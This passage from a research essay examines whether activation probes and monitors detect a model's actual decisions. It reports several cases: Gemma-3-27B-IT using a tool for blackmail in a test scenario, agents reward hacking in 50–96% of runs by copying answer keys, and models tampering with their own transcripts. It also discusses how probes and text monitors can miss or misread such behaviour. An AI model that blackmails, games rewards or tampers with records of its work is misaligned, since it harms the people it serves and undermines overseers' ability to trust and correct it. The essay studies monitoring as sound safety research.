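In the first case, the researchers used the direction that separates the activations of a fine-tuned coding model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from those of the original. It distinguished the two versions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but a direction that identifies which version is running needn't predict what the model is about to do. The score stayed below the alarm threshold in all 143 contexts audited just before the model's turn, and in all 342 cases where the researchers wrote the opening of an unsafe reply, known as a prefill, and the model continued it.

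Their probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which read the last token of unsafe prefills, identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but the best probe for the model's later behaviour reached only 0.801. It was 5.1 points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, a smaller gain than the situation-only probe's in the example above. When the researchers trained on one subject area and tested on another, they saw no gain in five of the six combinations, though a signal for the decision itself should have carried over better.

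The third case used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Fomin and colleagues placed Gemma in a scenario where it could use a tool for blackmail, and the emotion readings fit the events. They then compared two versions of the scenario that began with the same text, and the activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed.

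This result is unavoidable in a model that reads from left to right, but it is a useful check on how emotion readings are interpreted. A reading that rises during the shared text reflects something both versions have in common, so it can't be used to tell which one will end in blackmail.

Steering with the emotion vectors affected the model, but the evidence that the emotions were behind its choice weakened when the researchers steered along unrelated directions, for cats, weather, sports and geography. If steering towards "cats" can have a similar effect, the change may come from disturbing the model rather than from the emotion.

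An early signal in Claude Opus 4.6 had the same ambiguity. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In the five cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the other language well before the model wrote in it, so a monitor could have used them to predict the switch. But the descriptions suggested that the model suspected the user was a native Russian speaker. That is a belief about the situation, and the model might hold it without changing language.

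A probe can learn the wrong concept from its labels. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* examined a probe for malicious instructions on the screen of a computer-using agent. The probe had an AUROC of 0.998, but its labels recorded only whether an area where such instructions could appear was visible, so the score didn't show that the agent had recognised an attack.

### What a cheating signal can mean

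Reward hacking is a more promising target because the model's own conduct makes it wrong. An agent hacks its reward when it gets a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on which of three open-weight models was paired with which of three benchmarks. In some cases, models copied solutions from memory when told to work them out.

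Goodfire's researchers wrote simple synthetic code examples and computed a direction as the difference between two groups' average activations. They searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. The direction evidently responds to gaming a measure in general, not just in code.

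Goodfire says that probes built on this signal generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's written reasoning. This would be useful because written reasoning can mislead. Goodfire also says that models involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

A fair comparison between a probe and another monitor requires the same false-positive rate, because any monitor that raises more alarms will catch some cases the other missed, even if it isn't better. Over a long session, the comparison also depends on the pooling rule, as it did for the long attacks on Gemini.

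False alarms are less of a problem here than in ordinary traffic because cheating is so common. If half of all runs involve a hack, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is correct in about 99% of its alarms, compared with under 1% in the earlier example of ordinary traffic. But a high rate of cheating also makes it harder to tell whether a monitor is detecting the decision to cheat or just a situation in which models often cheat. In the worst combination Goodfire tested, an alarm that went off in every run would have been correct 96% of the time.

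"Knows it is cheating" could mean that a concept of cheating is active in the model while it cheats, which Goodfire's results support. It could also mean, more strongly, that the model has classified its own action as cheating. The passages that activated the direction were about other machines, so it might also respond when an agent reads about cheating or reasons that it shouldn't cheat. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need runs in which cheating comes up and the agent then does the task honestly. "Knows" might also imply that the concept guides the model's behavior, which only an intervention can test.

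*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) provides evidence from such an intervention. Its method, Representational Effective Theory, summarises a model's activations as a few states and learns how the model moves between them. The monitor came from an early version of a coding model, without examples of the model's own hacks. Reinforcement learning then made hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor detected it in the later version and located it within the run. The model's states moved from problem solving to reasoning about an exploit, and then to carrying it out.

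Steering with the same representation suppressed hacking while preserving correct, honest answers, so the representation the monitor uses influences behaviour. Comparing this with steering along unrelated directions, as in the comparison that weakened the emotion result, would show how specific the influence is.

### Before an alarm counts as reading a plan

The signal has to come before both the act and any text that reveals it, or a text monitor could raise the same alarm. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* reports that a linear probe on the activations during a model's reasoning predicted an unsafe final answer better than people, language models or text classifiers did. In *probing for calibrated rare action*, however, the probe separated the email-related tasks with an AUROC of 0.83, below the 0.90 of a classifier that only counted the words in the prompts.

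The probe's score also has to differ between runs that begin in the same situation and end differently. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can lead to harm in some runs and not in others. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, so the score there is too. If 30% of the runs end in harm, the best possible score at that point is 30% for all of them. A probe can separate the runs only after their text begins to diverge. Researchers could therefore run one tempting prompt many times and compare how soon the probe and a text monitor given the same tokens score the harmful runs above the rest.

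The poetry experiment doesn't meet this requirement. Its signal came early, and changing it changed the line, but "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so nothing there showed which word a particular run would end with.

Finally, changing the signal should change the action more than an unrelated change of the same size does. *a necessity check for linear safety probes* points out that the best direction for detecting a behaviour may not be the one that steers it or the one whose removal stops it. According to the post, only removal proves that the model depends on the direction. Where researchers intervene also matters, because changing the activation at a rhyme word may only change the model's record of the prompt.

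A probe that fails the intervention test can still help detect the behaviour as long as the model doesn't change. Training can break the link between the behaviour and a signal the model doesn't use, especially if developers reward the model for keeping the probe's score low. Qu also used the monitor's representation to guide training, which reduced hacking and increased the rate of correct, honest answers. This result is encouraging, but Alfano and colleagues' warning about using probe scores in training still applies.
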